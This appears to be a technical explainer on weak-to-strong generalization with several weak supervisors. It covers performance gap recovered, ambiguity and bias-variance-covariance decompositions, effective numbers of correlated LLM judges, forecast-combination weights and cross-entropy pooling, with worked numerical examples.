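# Error diversity among weak supervisors and theoretical bounds on weak-to-strong gain

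## Weak supervisors, stronger students and how improvement is measured

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model learns a task only from the labels of a less accurate model or person and becomes more accurate than that source. This result is surprising but common in machine learning. The less accurate source is the *weak supervisor*, and the model that learns from it is the *student*. AI safety researchers care about this because people may have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably check, such as a million lines of intricate code, and their labels will then contain mistakes.

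Most of the theory covers one supervisor and one student. In practice, labels tend to come from several sources at once. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, mention models of different sizes, hand-written rules, language models acting as judges, and human experts. With several supervisors, the much older theory of ensembles becomes relevant, because it gives the amount of error that averaging removes when sources disagree. It is less obvious whether the student benefits too, because a student drops some of its supervisors' errors even without averaging.

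### The 2023 experiment

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) ran the experiment that gave the field its name. They fine-tuned a small language model, the supervisor, on true labels and had it label fresh examples (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower job). They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels. They did this with models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language classification datasets, on chess puzzles, and on the data behind ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts which of several answers people will prefer. In nearly every setting the student was more accurate than its supervisor, even though it could have learned to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues explain this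 by saying that the large model had already learned most of the task in its original training, so the weak labels only had to indicate which task to perform. They also warned that their setup may be easier than the problem it is meant to represent, because future models may be much better at imitating human mistakes than a large model is at imitating a small one's, and because the original training data already contained many human-level answers to tasks like these.

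To put a number on the improvement they introduced the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Each term is a score on held-out test data, and the ceiling is the score of the large model trained on true labels. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor and 1 when it reaches the ceiling.

For real figures, take Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, who trained 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets. On average the supervisors scored 79.2%, the students trained on their labels 82.5%, and the same students trained on true labels 86.3%. The gap is 7.1 points and the students closed 3.3 of them, so the PGR of these averages is about 0.46. (Before any of this training the "strong" students scored 75.1%, lower than their supervisors.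 Strength here means what the model can do once trained.)

Burns and colleagues found PGRs above 0.2 on the language tasks even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess, PGR ranged from about zero to more than 0.4, depending on the gap between supervisor and student. On reward modelling, it was usually about 0.1.

PGR is still the standard measure, but each value applies only to one pair of models and one dataset. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four existing methods by hand on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97. But when the researchers applied one of the agents' better methods to a production-scale model, it added half a point, which was within the noise.

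PGR is also uninformative when there is almost no gap to recover. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the experiment on 25 datasets and had to set four aside because supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect. PGR can also be negative, which happens when the student is less accurate than its supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) had a supervisor trained on clean photographs label corrupted ones, and the student was less accurate than the supervisor for 11 of 19 kinds of corruption.

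A student trained on weak labels could in principle outscore the student trained on true labels, whose accuracy is used as the ceiling in PGR. Goel and colleagues looked at the test questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on true labels got wrong. The student trained on weak labels answered 42.2% of them correctly, so it had learned something from its supervisor that training on true labels had not taught it. Goel and colleagues calculate that a student would score 89.2% if it correctly answered every question that either the supervisor or the student trained on true labels got right. With that score as the ceiling, the PGR falls from 0.46 to 0.33.

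### Labels, errors and what a student can learn

Write $x$ for an input, say an essay, and $f(x)$ for the *target*, the value a correct label would report, say the score the essay deserves. There are $m$ weak supervisors, and supervisor $j$ gives the label

$$g_j(x) = f(x) + e_j(x),$$

where $e_j$ is its error. Li and Cai, who use the same notation, assume nothing about these errors. They need not cancel out over many inputs, and two supervisors may make the same ones.

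The *averaged label* is the mean of the supervisors' labels, $\bar g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j g_j$. Each label is the target $f$ plus an error $e_j$, so the error of the averaged label is the mean of the errors, $\bar e = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j e_j$. If the labels are weighted unequally and the weights sum to one, the error is the sum of the $e_j$ with the same weights. If the weights do not sum to one, the error also includes a multiple of $f$.

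The *squared error* of a labelling function $g$ is $\mathbb{E}[(g(x) - f(x))^2]$, its squared difference from the target $f$, averaged over inputs in proportion to how often they occur. For a yes-or-no question, the target can be 0 or 1 and a label any number in between. Experiments mostly report accuracy, which depends only on which side of one half each label falls, so a student's squared error can improve without any change in its accuracy.

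The *student class* is the set of functions the student can learn in training. In the case that theorists study most, the strong model's internal features stay fixed and training adjusts one linear layer on top of them, so the class consists of all linear functions of those features. This class is *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in the class. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) use convexity to prove the main theorem of *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. *Realizability* is the further assumption that the target lies in the student class, so that with enough perfect labels the student would make no errors.

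In this kind of theory, the student can improve on its supervisor because the student's hypothesis class is limited. If the class contained the weak labels, a student with unlimited data would reproduce them exactly and the PGR would be zero, as Burns and colleagues point out for naive training.

In an example small enough to check by hand, two supervisors, A and B, score four equally likely essays. Essays 3 and 4 have identical student features, so the student class contains only functions that give them the same score. The target also gives them the same score, so realizability holds.

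| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Supervisor A | 7 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Supervisor B | 5 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Averaged label | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 1.75 |
| Student | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 1.25 |

Training on the averaged labels picks the function in the student's class that is closest to them. The student has to give essays 3 and 4 the same score, so the best fit to their labels of 7 and 5 is 6, which happens to be correct. It can match the labels for essays 1 and 2 exactly, so it copies their errors.

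### Errors as arrows

If the example is reduced to two essays, a scoring function is a pair of numbers, which can be plotted as a point with the first essay's score on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. The target is one point, and each supervisor is another. A supervisor's error is the arrow from the target to that supervisor's point, and its squared error is the squared length of the arrow divided by two, the number of essays.

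Now suppose each supervisor makes one mistake of two points. If A is too high on the first essay and B is too high on the second, their arrows are at a right angle. The averaged label is halfway between the two tips, and its squared error is 1, compared with 2 for each supervisor. If both supervisors make the same mistake, the arrows coincide and averaging gains nothing. If one is two points too high on the first essay and the other is two points too low on it, the errors cancel and the averaged label matches the target.

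Errors on four essays need four dimensions, and errors on a whole population of inputs may need infinitely many, but lengths, angles and Pythagoras's theorem still apply. The angle between two errors depends on $\mathbb{E}[e_j(x)\,e_k(x)]$, the average of their product. When this is zero the errors are *orthogonal*, as A's and B's are in the table, because A and B are never wrong on the same essay. Statistical correlation is slightly different because it first subtracts each supervisor's average error. If two supervisors both mark everything too high, their arrows point largely the same way, but the correlation does not include this shared upward bias.

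The theory relies on two distances in this picture. The *ambiguity* is the average squared distance between the supervisors' labels and their average, and it can be computed without the target. The *misfit* is the distance between the trained student and the labels it learned from.

### Better than what?

A student's *gain* is a supervisor's error minus the student's error. With one supervisor that is clear enough. With several, "the supervisor" could mean the averaged label on which the student trained, or the average supervisor (the mean of the individual squared errors), or the best one. A student trained on true labels is a fourth possible comparison. For the student in the table, whose squared error is 1.25, they come out like this:

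| Compared with | Its squared error | Student's gain | PGR from that starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average supervisor | 3.5 | 2.25 | 0.64 |
| Averaged label | 1.75 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Best supervisor (A) | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Student trained on true labels | 0 | −1.25 | none |

So the same student can have a PGR of 0.64 or −0.25, depending only on the starting point. Li and Cai prove more generally that none of these three results guarantees another: beating the student's own averaged label, beating the best single supervisor, and matching a student trained on true labels.

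The student looks best when its gain is measured from the average supervisor. Of the 2.25 in the first row, 1.75 comes from averaging the two sets of labels, before any student is trained, and only 0.5 comes from training. Under squared error the averaged label is never worse than the average supervisor, so a PGR that starts from the average supervisor always counts whatever averaging achieved as part of the student's gain. Jeon and colleagues, who train students on several weak models at once, measure PGR this way. This is legitimate, but their figures measure something different from figures that start at the combined labels. The best supervisor is often the comparison that matters in practice, since anyone who could identify A would do better to use A's scores than this student's. But identifying A takes true labels, and people usually rely on weak supervisors because true labels are scarce.

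### The two questions

Does adding supervisors help the student? And does making them more varied help it?

Adding a supervisor helps only if it lowers the student's own error. Gain is the wrong measure of help because adding a supervisor changes both the labels and the student. In the essay example, a student trained on A alone copies A exactly, so it has an error of 1 and no gain. Adding B raises the gain over the averaged label to 0.5, but the student's error also rises, to 1.25. A student trained on B alone has an error of 4 and a gain of 2 over B. Adding A cuts the error to 1.25, even though the gain falls to 0.5.

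The second question requires that each supervisor stay as accurate as before. Suppose B had scored essay 1 four points too low and essay 2 correctly, with the same errors on essays 3 and 4. B's squared error would still be 6, but its error on essay 1 would now offset A's, and the student trained on the averaged label would have an error of 0.25, well below even A's. This constructed example shows only that variety can help. How often and how much it helps depends on which errors differ and which of them the student would have dropped anyway.

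Experiments seldom separate the two questions. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) replaced one generalist supervisor with several specialists and improved on the single-supervisor student by over 15% on an image benchmark, but this changed the number of supervisors and their variety together, and their method also filtered out doubtful labels. In *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025), each new weak model trains mainly on what the earlier ones got wrong, so adding a model also increases variety by design.

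## How disagreement lowers the squared error of averaged labels

A student trained on averaged labels can copy only the errors that remain after averaging, so the size of those errors matters before training starts. Under squared error, the averaged label's error is lower than the supervisors' mean error by exactly their ambiguity, which is the mean squared difference between each supervisor's label and the average. This holds wherever the supervisors' errors come from.

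### The ambiguity decomposition

Krogh and Vedelsby proved this in the mid-1990s for committees of neural networks, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. On every input,

$$(\bar g - f)^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j (g_j - f)^2 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_j (g_j - \bar g)^2.$$

The squared error of the averaged label equals the supervisors' average squared error minus the ambiguity. The same equation holds when each term is averaged over a population of inputs.

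The proof takes one line of algebra. Split each supervisor's error into its distance from the averaged label and the averaged label's distance from the target, $g_j - f = (g_j - \bar g) + (\bar g - f)$. Then square it and average over supervisors:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_j (g_j - f)^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j (g_j - \bar g)^2 + (\bar g - f)^2 + 2(\bar g - f)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_j (g_j - \bar g).$$

The last sum is zero, because deviations from a mean cancel. Moving the ambiguity to the other side gives the result.

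Suppose an essay deserves a score of 10 and three supervisors give it 8, 13 and 12. The averaged label is 11, so its squared error is 1. The supervisors' squared errors are 4, 9 and 4, with a mean of 5.67. The squared distances of their scores from 11 are 9, 4 and 1, with a mean of 4.67. The squared error of the averaged label equals the first mean minus the second, 5.67 − 4.67 = 1.

If all three supervisors score the essay five points higher, at 13, 18 and 17, they disagree exactly as much as before, so the ambiguity is still 4.67. But the averaged label is now 16 and its squared error is 36, which is the supervisors' average squared error of 40.67 minus the ambiguity. Adding the same number to every label doesn't change the differences between them, so neither ambiguity nor any other comparison among the labels can be used to detect shared error.

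Squared error cannot be negative, so the supervisors' average squared error is at least as large as the ambiguity. If they disagree strongly, some of them must be far from the target, but agreement doesn't show that they are close to it. Krogh and Vedelsby used disagreement to decide which examples to label next. At each step they drew 800 random inputs and requested the correct value for the one on which their five networks disagreed most. The networks ended up significantly more accurate than with randomly chosen examples. The same method could direct scarce clean labels to inputs on which weak supervisors disagree, though it would miss any input on which they all make the same mistake.

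The decomposition also holds when the equal weights $1/m$ are replaced by weights $w_j$ that sum to one, with $\bar g = \sum_j w_j g_j$. The deviations still cancel, since $\sum_j w_j (g_j - \bar g) = \bar g - \bar g = 0$, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. With weights of ½, ¼ and ¼ on the labels 8, 13 and 12, the averaged label is 10.25 and the equation becomes 0.06 = 5.25 − 5.19. If no weight is negative, the ambiguity cannot be negative, so the squared error of the averaged label never exceeds the supervisors' mean squared error under the same weights.

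### Bias, variance and covariance

The ambiguity decomposition describes labels that already exist. To predict what another ten supervisors would add, one needs to know how their errors relate to each other, and for this Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, derived a different breakdown. For equal weights it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar e^2] = \overline{\text{bias}}^2 + \frac{1}{m}\,\overline{\text{var}} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{m}\Big)\overline{\text{cov}}.$$

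Ueda and Nakano averaged over repeated training runs of the models. The algebra is the same for a fixed set of supervisors if we average over inputs instead. A supervisor's bias is then its average error, such as marking two points too high on average. Its variance measures how much its error changes from one input to the next, and the covariance of two supervisors measures how much their errors rise and fall together. The bars stand for averages over supervisors, or over pairs of supervisors for the covariance.

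The formula follows from counting. The expected square of $\bar e$ is the square of its mean plus its variance. Its mean is the average of the biases. Its variance is $1/m^2$ times a sum of $m^2$ terms, of which $m$ are variances and $m(m-1)$ are covariances. (The economist Harry Markowitz had published an equivalent formula in 1952 for the risk of a portfolio of investments, as Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, point out.)

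As the number of supervisors $m$ increases, the variance term shrinks towards zero, but the covariance term grows towards the average covariance. The bias term has no $1/m$ factor. Averaging cancels biases in opposite directions, but a bias that all supervisors share stays the same size however many there are.

A simple case makes the limit visible. Let every supervisor be unbiased, with the same error variance $\sigma^2$, and let every pair of errors have the same correlation $\rho$. Each covariance is then $\rho\sigma^2$, and the squared error of the averaged label is

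$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{m}\Big)\rho\sigma^2 = \sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\Big).$$

As the number of supervisors $m$ grows, the error of the averaged label falls toward $\sigma^2\rho$. The ambiguity here is $\sigma^2$ minus the error of the averaged label, which equals $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(1-1/m)$. The table gives the averaged label's error as a fraction of one supervisor's error.

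| Correlation ρ | 1 supervisor | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Averaging the labels of five supervisors whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 gives a lower squared error than averaging any number with a correlation of 0.4, and two independent supervisors do better than any number with a correlation of 0.6. Once a panel has a handful of members, lowering the correlation therefore reduces the error more than adding members of the same kind.

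Negatively correlated errors lower the squared error of the average further, and the errors of two supervisors with a correlation of −1 cancel completely. But a variance cannot be negative, so the common correlation among $m$ supervisors cannot be lower than $-1/(m-1)$, which is about −0.11 for ten supervisors. The errors in a large panel therefore cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with each other.

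### The effective number of supervisors

The same formula converts a panel of correlated supervisors into an equivalent number of independent ones. Averaging $n$ independent supervisors leaves an error of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting this equal to the error above and solving for $n$ gives the *effective number of supervisors*,

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

It equals $m$ when the errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are identical. As $m$ grows it approaches a ceiling of $1/\rho$.

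*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models as judges on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli took 1,000 items from a dataset with 100 human annotations per item and counted the most common human answer as correct. Individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items.

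The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391 over the 36 pairs, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Kohli simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent mistakes, and their majority vote was right about 94% of the time. The real panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%.

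Some of this shared error may come from mistakes in the answer key. On 22 of the 51 items, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the answer that counted as correct. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, Kohli found that the effective number was still only 2.67.

Judges from different companies did not reliably make different errors. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of independent votes fell to 1.93. In contrast, *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling e-commerce data, reports a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Its panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed each of its members, so a panel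 can be useful even when its effective number is low.

With unlimited judges like Kohli's, the limit is 1/0.391, or about 2.56, effective votes. The nine judges had already reached 85% of that limit, and all possible panels of five averaged 1.96. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models on the same family of tasks and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. This is about what Kohli's nine provided, because the 32 models' errors were more correlated on average (about 0.43 to 0.49, inferred from the formula).

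Kohli concludes that no panel of current models can exceed about 2.6, which is a stronger claim than the formula supports. That ceiling assumes that new judges are as correlated with the panel, and with each other, as the present members are on average. Correlations in Kohli's panel ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, and a panel in which every pair had the lowest of these correlations would have a ceiling of about 6.

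### What carries over to right-or-wrong labels

The derivation above was for numerical errors with a mean of zero, but Kohli's errors are 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) repeats the derivation for such variables and shows that the formula still holds arithmetically. With these errors, the formula measures how much the share of wrong judges varies from item to item. It requires all judges to be wrong about equally often, which is roughly true of Kohli's panel. For an existing panel, the correlations need not be equal, because only their average enters the sum, but equal correlations matter for the ceiling.

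A low variance in the share of wrong judges is not the same as a low share. On a yes-or-no question, the averaged label misses the target by exactly the share of judges that are wrong. If each judge is wrong with frequency $p$, the squared error of the averaged label is

$$p^2 + p(1-p)\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\Big).$$

Adding judges reduces only the second part. With $p = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.4$, the squared error is 0.30 for one judge, 0.19 for nine and 0.17 for unlimited judges. Even with unlimited independent judges, the error would be 0.09, because on average 30% of them are still wrong. A majority vote can remove this remaining error, but the effective number does not determine the vote's accuracy.

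*Cognitive Cells* (2026) points out that when there are more than two options, judges may give different wrong answers, and the correct answer can then win with a minority of the votes. A correlation between right-or-wrong scores treats two different wrong answers as the same mistake.

An effective number also leaves out how accurate the judges are individually. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels on 400 pairs of answers where the better answer was known. Ten open-weight judges (five models, each with two prompts) were equivalent to 3.75 independent ones, and their majority picked the better answer 60% of the time, with ties counting as failures. Three frontier judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had an average error correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to only 1.41 independent ones, but their majority was right 93% of the time. The formula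 for squared error, $\sigma^2/m_{\text{eff}}$, also suggests this can happen, since a small $\sigma^2$ lowers the error just as a large $m_{\text{eff}}$ does.

### Why diversity is not free

Making supervisors disagree more does not necessarily lower the squared error of their averaged labels. Ambiguity enters the decomposition with a minus sign, but increasing it requires changing the supervisors' labels, which also changes their individual errors.

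Go back to the target of 10 and the labels 8, 13 and 12. Here are two ways of changing the third supervisor's label to increase the ambiguity:

| Labels | Average supervisor's squared error | Ambiguity | Squared error of averaged label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 13, 12 | 5.67 | 4.67 | 1 |
| 8, 13, 8 | 5.67 | 5.56 | 0.11 |
| 8, 13, 16 | 16.33 | 10.89 | 5.44 |

Changing the 12 to an 8 leaves that supervisor two points off, but on the other side of the target. The supervisors' average squared error stays the same, so the squared error of the averaged label falls by the full increase in ambiguity. Changing the 12 to a 16 more than doubles the ambiguity but makes the averaged label much worse, because the supervisors' average squared error rises by 10.67 and the ambiguity by only 6.22.

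The difference is the direction of the change. If the averaged label is off by $\bar e$ on some input and one supervisor's label moves by $\delta$, the averaged label moves by $\delta/m$. Its squared error falls only if it moves towards the target by less than $2|\bar e|$. Here the averaged label was one point too high, so the third supervisor's label had to go down by less than six points. Ambiguity can't be used to find the right direction, because that depends on the target.

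Brown and colleagues show the same conflict with the bias-variance-covariance formula. They write the average supervisor's error and the ambiguity in terms of bias, variance and covariance, and both contain the average variance plus the spread of the supervisors' biases. This shared term cancels when one subtracts the ambiguity from the average error. Making supervisors more erratic, or giving them different biases around the same average, therefore raises both the ambiguity and the average error. The averaged label improves only with lower covariance, lower variance or a smaller average bias.

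Increasing disagreement can make individual members less accurate, and this only sometimes improves their average. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extends the decomposition to several other losses. It also reports an experiment in which groups of small and larger neural networks were trained to recognise handwritten digits. The small networks disagreed more, but the larger ones were individually so much better that their combination performed better. In *Learning with ensembles*, Sollich and Krogh solved a simple model of linear learners exactly and found that a large ensemble does best when its members overfit, meaning that each has learned some of the noise in its own training data. Overfitting makes each member less accurate, but averaging removes much of the added error.

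### When a less accurate supervisor helps

Suppose $m$ supervisors already produce an averaged label with squared error $V$, and a new supervisor with squared error $v$ is available. Let $c = \mathbb{E}[\bar e\, e_{\text{new}}]$ be the average product of the panel's error and the newcomer's. With equal weights for all $m+1$ supervisors, the squared error becomes

$$\frac{m^2 V + 2mc + v}{(m+1)^2},$$

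which is lower than $V$ exactly when

$$v < (2m+1)V - 2mc.$$

If the newcomer's error is orthogonal to the panel's, so that $c = 0$, a second supervisor lowers the squared error of the average as long as its own squared error is less than three times the first's. A tenth supervisor helps if its squared error is less than 19 times that of the nine-member average. In the four-essay example, supervisor B's error is orthogonal to A's, but B's squared error is 6 and A's is 1, so averaging B with A gives a higher squared error than using A alone.

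As the correlation between two supervisors' errors rises, the largest error the second can have while still improving the averaged label falls quickly. If both supervisors are unbiased and the second has twice the squared error of the first, adding the second helps only when the correlation is below about 0.35. At Kohli's average correlation of 0.39, the averaged label would be slightly worse than the first supervisor's label alone.

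Equal weighting is often the problem in such cases. If the added supervisor gets a small enough weight, it lowers the error whenever $c < V$, however large $v$ is. For unbiased errors, this means that their correlation must be below $\sqrt{V/v}$, so the supervisor with twice the squared error now helps at any correlation below 0.71. Adding B also helps, since weights of 6/7 for A and 1/7 for B give the averaged label a squared error of 0.86, which is lower than A's.

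Li and colleagues found that weaker judges can improve a panel even when all votes count equally. They started with their five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two, which raised the majority's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points on all four of their datasets. The judges they added ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy, and those they removed ranked between 1st and 6th. The strong judges were expendable because they duplicated each other. Li and colleagues needed the correct answers to measure these gains, so anyone without those answers would have to find the right exchange some other way.

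### The Bates-Granger weights

The weights for A and B are a special case of a result from economic forecasting. In 1969 John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the weights that minimise the error variance of two combined forecasts, and Paul Newbold and Granger later extended them to any number, as Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, recount. Put the error covariances of unbiased supervisors into a matrix $\Sigma$, and let $\mathbf{1}$ be a column of ones. The best weights that sum to one are

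$$w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}},$$

and the squared error they leave is $1/(\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1})$. At these weights every supervisor's error has the same covariance with the error of the combined label. If one supervisor's covariance were lower, shifting some weight to it would reduce the error further.

When the errors are uncorrelated, each supervisor's weight is inversely proportional to its error variance. When the errors are strongly correlated, a poor supervisor can receive a negative weight. Krogh and Vedelsby do not allow negative weights, so such a supervisor gets zero weight. Either way, the combined label is at least as accurate as the best supervisor's, because giving that supervisor all the weight is one of the options.

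Equal weights are best when all supervisors have the same error variance and all pairs have the same correlation. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves a similar condition for forecasts that are whole probability distributions. The floor of $\sigma^2\rho$ was derived for this case of equal variances and correlations, so no other weights that sum to one can get below it. Bates-Granger weights use differences between supervisors to minimise the error of the label. Minimising the error of a student trained on that label may require different weights.

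Calculating the weights also requires $\Sigma$, which has 45 distinct entries for nine supervisors. Estimating it requires clean labels to measure the errors. Forecasters have found for decades that a plain average often beats weights estimated from data. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) cites Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis's explanation that when the best weights are close to equal, the noise in estimating them adds more error than the weights can remove. Kohli had the same problem with weights based on the correlations between judges. Even when estimated using correct answers, these weights raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1% on one dataset but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on another.

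## What disagreement does under cross-entropy and majority voting

Supervision of language models is mostly classification: a supervisor decides which of two replies is better, or whether an answer is correct. Developers rarely use squared error for this. They usually train on *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, and evaluate by counting wrong answers. Disagreement still lowers the cross-entropy of the combined label by an exact amount that can be computed without the target, if the supervisors' probabilities are combined in the right way. There is no such amount for counted errors, and a majority vote can be wrong more often than the average supervisor.

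### Bregman divergences

Squared error and cross-entropy belong to the same family. Take a smooth function $\phi$ whose graph curves upwards everywhere, and draw its tangent at the label $g$. At any other point the graph lies above the tangent. The height of the gap at the target $f$ is the *Bregman divergence*:

$$B_\phi(f, g) = \phi(f) - \phi(g) - \phi'(g)\,(f - g).$$

It is zero when the label equals the target and positive otherwise. With $\phi(g) = g^2$ the gap is $(f-g)^2$, so a label of 0.3 for a target of 1 costs 0.49. With $\phi(g) = g\ln g + (1-g)\ln(1-g)$ it is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

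$$K(f, g) = f\ln\frac{f}{g} + (1-f)\ln\frac{1-f}{1-g},$$

where $f$ and $g$ are probabilities that the answer is yes. If the target is exactly 0 or 1, the KL divergence equals the cross-entropy, and a label of 0.3 for a true yes costs $-\ln 0.3 = 1.20$. A confident mistake costs far more here than under squared error. As the label for a true yes approaches zero, its squared error approaches 1 but its cross-entropy grows without limit.

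### The centroid combiner

Wood and colleagues prove that every loss in this family has its own ambiguity decomposition:

$$B_\phi(f, c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j B_\phi(f, g_j) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_j B_\phi(c, g_j).$$

The loss of the combined label $c$ equals the supervisors' average loss minus their average divergence from $c$, which does not depend on the target. This holds only if $c$ is the *centroid*, the label that minimises the average divergence $\frac{1}{m}\sum_j B_\phi(c, g_j)$. The centroid satisfies $\phi'(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \phi'(g_j)$, so it can be found by applying the slope $\phi'$ to each label, taking the ordinary mean of the results and inverting $\phi'$.

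The proof subtracts the loss of the combined label $c$ from the supervisors' average loss. In $B_\phi(f, g)$, the target $f$ appears only in $\phi(f)$ and $-\phi'(g)f$. The average loss therefore depends on $f$ only through $\phi(f) - mf$, where $m$ is the mean of $\phi'(g)$ over the supervisors, and the loss of $c$ depends on it only through $\phi(f) - \phi'(c)f$. If $\phi'(c) = m$, these terms cancel, so the difference is the same for every target. When $f = c$, the loss of $c$ is zero, so the difference equals the supervisors' average divergence from $c$.

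For squared error the slope is $2g$, so the centroid is the ordinary averaged label and the equation reduces to Krogh and Vedelsby's. For cross-entropy the slope is the log odds, $\ln\frac{g}{1-g}$. Averaging log odds is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for each answer and rescaling these means to sum to one. The geometric-mean form also works with more than two answers. For neural networks, this means averaging the *logits*, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Forecasters call the method logarithmic pooling, and *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites evidence that it does very well on real forecasts.

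### Geometric and arithmetic averages

Suppose two supervisors give probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97 that an answer is correct. Their log odds are 0.85 and 3.48, with a mean of 2.16, which converts back to a probability of 0.897. The arithmetic mean is 0.835. The cross-entropy of each depends on whether the answer really is correct:

| Truth | Average supervisor | Geometric mean (0.897) | Arithmetic mean (0.835) |
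|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.1936 | 0.1090 | 0.1803 |
| Incorrect | 2.3553 | 2.2707 | 1.8018 |

The normalised geometric mean beats the average supervisor by 0.0846 in both rows. The two labels alone determine this gap. Before rescaling, the geometric means for "correct" and "incorrect" are 0.824 and 0.095, which sum to 0.919, and $-\ln 0.919$ is 0.085. The more the supervisors disagree, the further the sum falls below one. *Bias-variance decompositions* (Heskes, 2025) derives the same expression for any number of answers.

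The arithmetic mean also beats the average supervisor in both rows. It can never do worse, because $-\ln$ is convex, so its value at an average is never higher than the average of its values. But the gain over the average supervisor is now 0.01 if the answer is correct and 0.55 if it is not. In general, the gain equals the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right answer. Computing it requires knowing which answer is right, so the gain is no longer a label-free measure of disagreement.

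*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the decomposition to plain averages of AI forecasts and extends it to the log score, which is cross-entropy with the sign reversed. The gain over the average forecaster is supposed to equal the disagreement there too, but for a plain average this is exact only under squared error. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (Audhkhasi, Sethy and colleagues, 2013) derives an approximate version for arithmetic means under other smooth losses, but its disagreement term contains a factor that depends on the target. The approximation is good when every label is near the target or when the curvature of the loss hardly varies. The curvature of cross-entropy rises steeply as the probability given to the correct answer approaches zero, so the approximation is least reliable when supervisors are confidently wrong.

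None of this makes the geometric mean more accurate. In the example, the arithmetic mean has the lower expected cross-entropy unless such answers are correct more than 87% of the time. The geometric mean has a better worst case relative to the supervisors, 0.085 here compared with 0.01 for the arithmetic mean. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, prove that no other way of combining predictions guarantees a larger improvement over trusting a supervisor picked at random.

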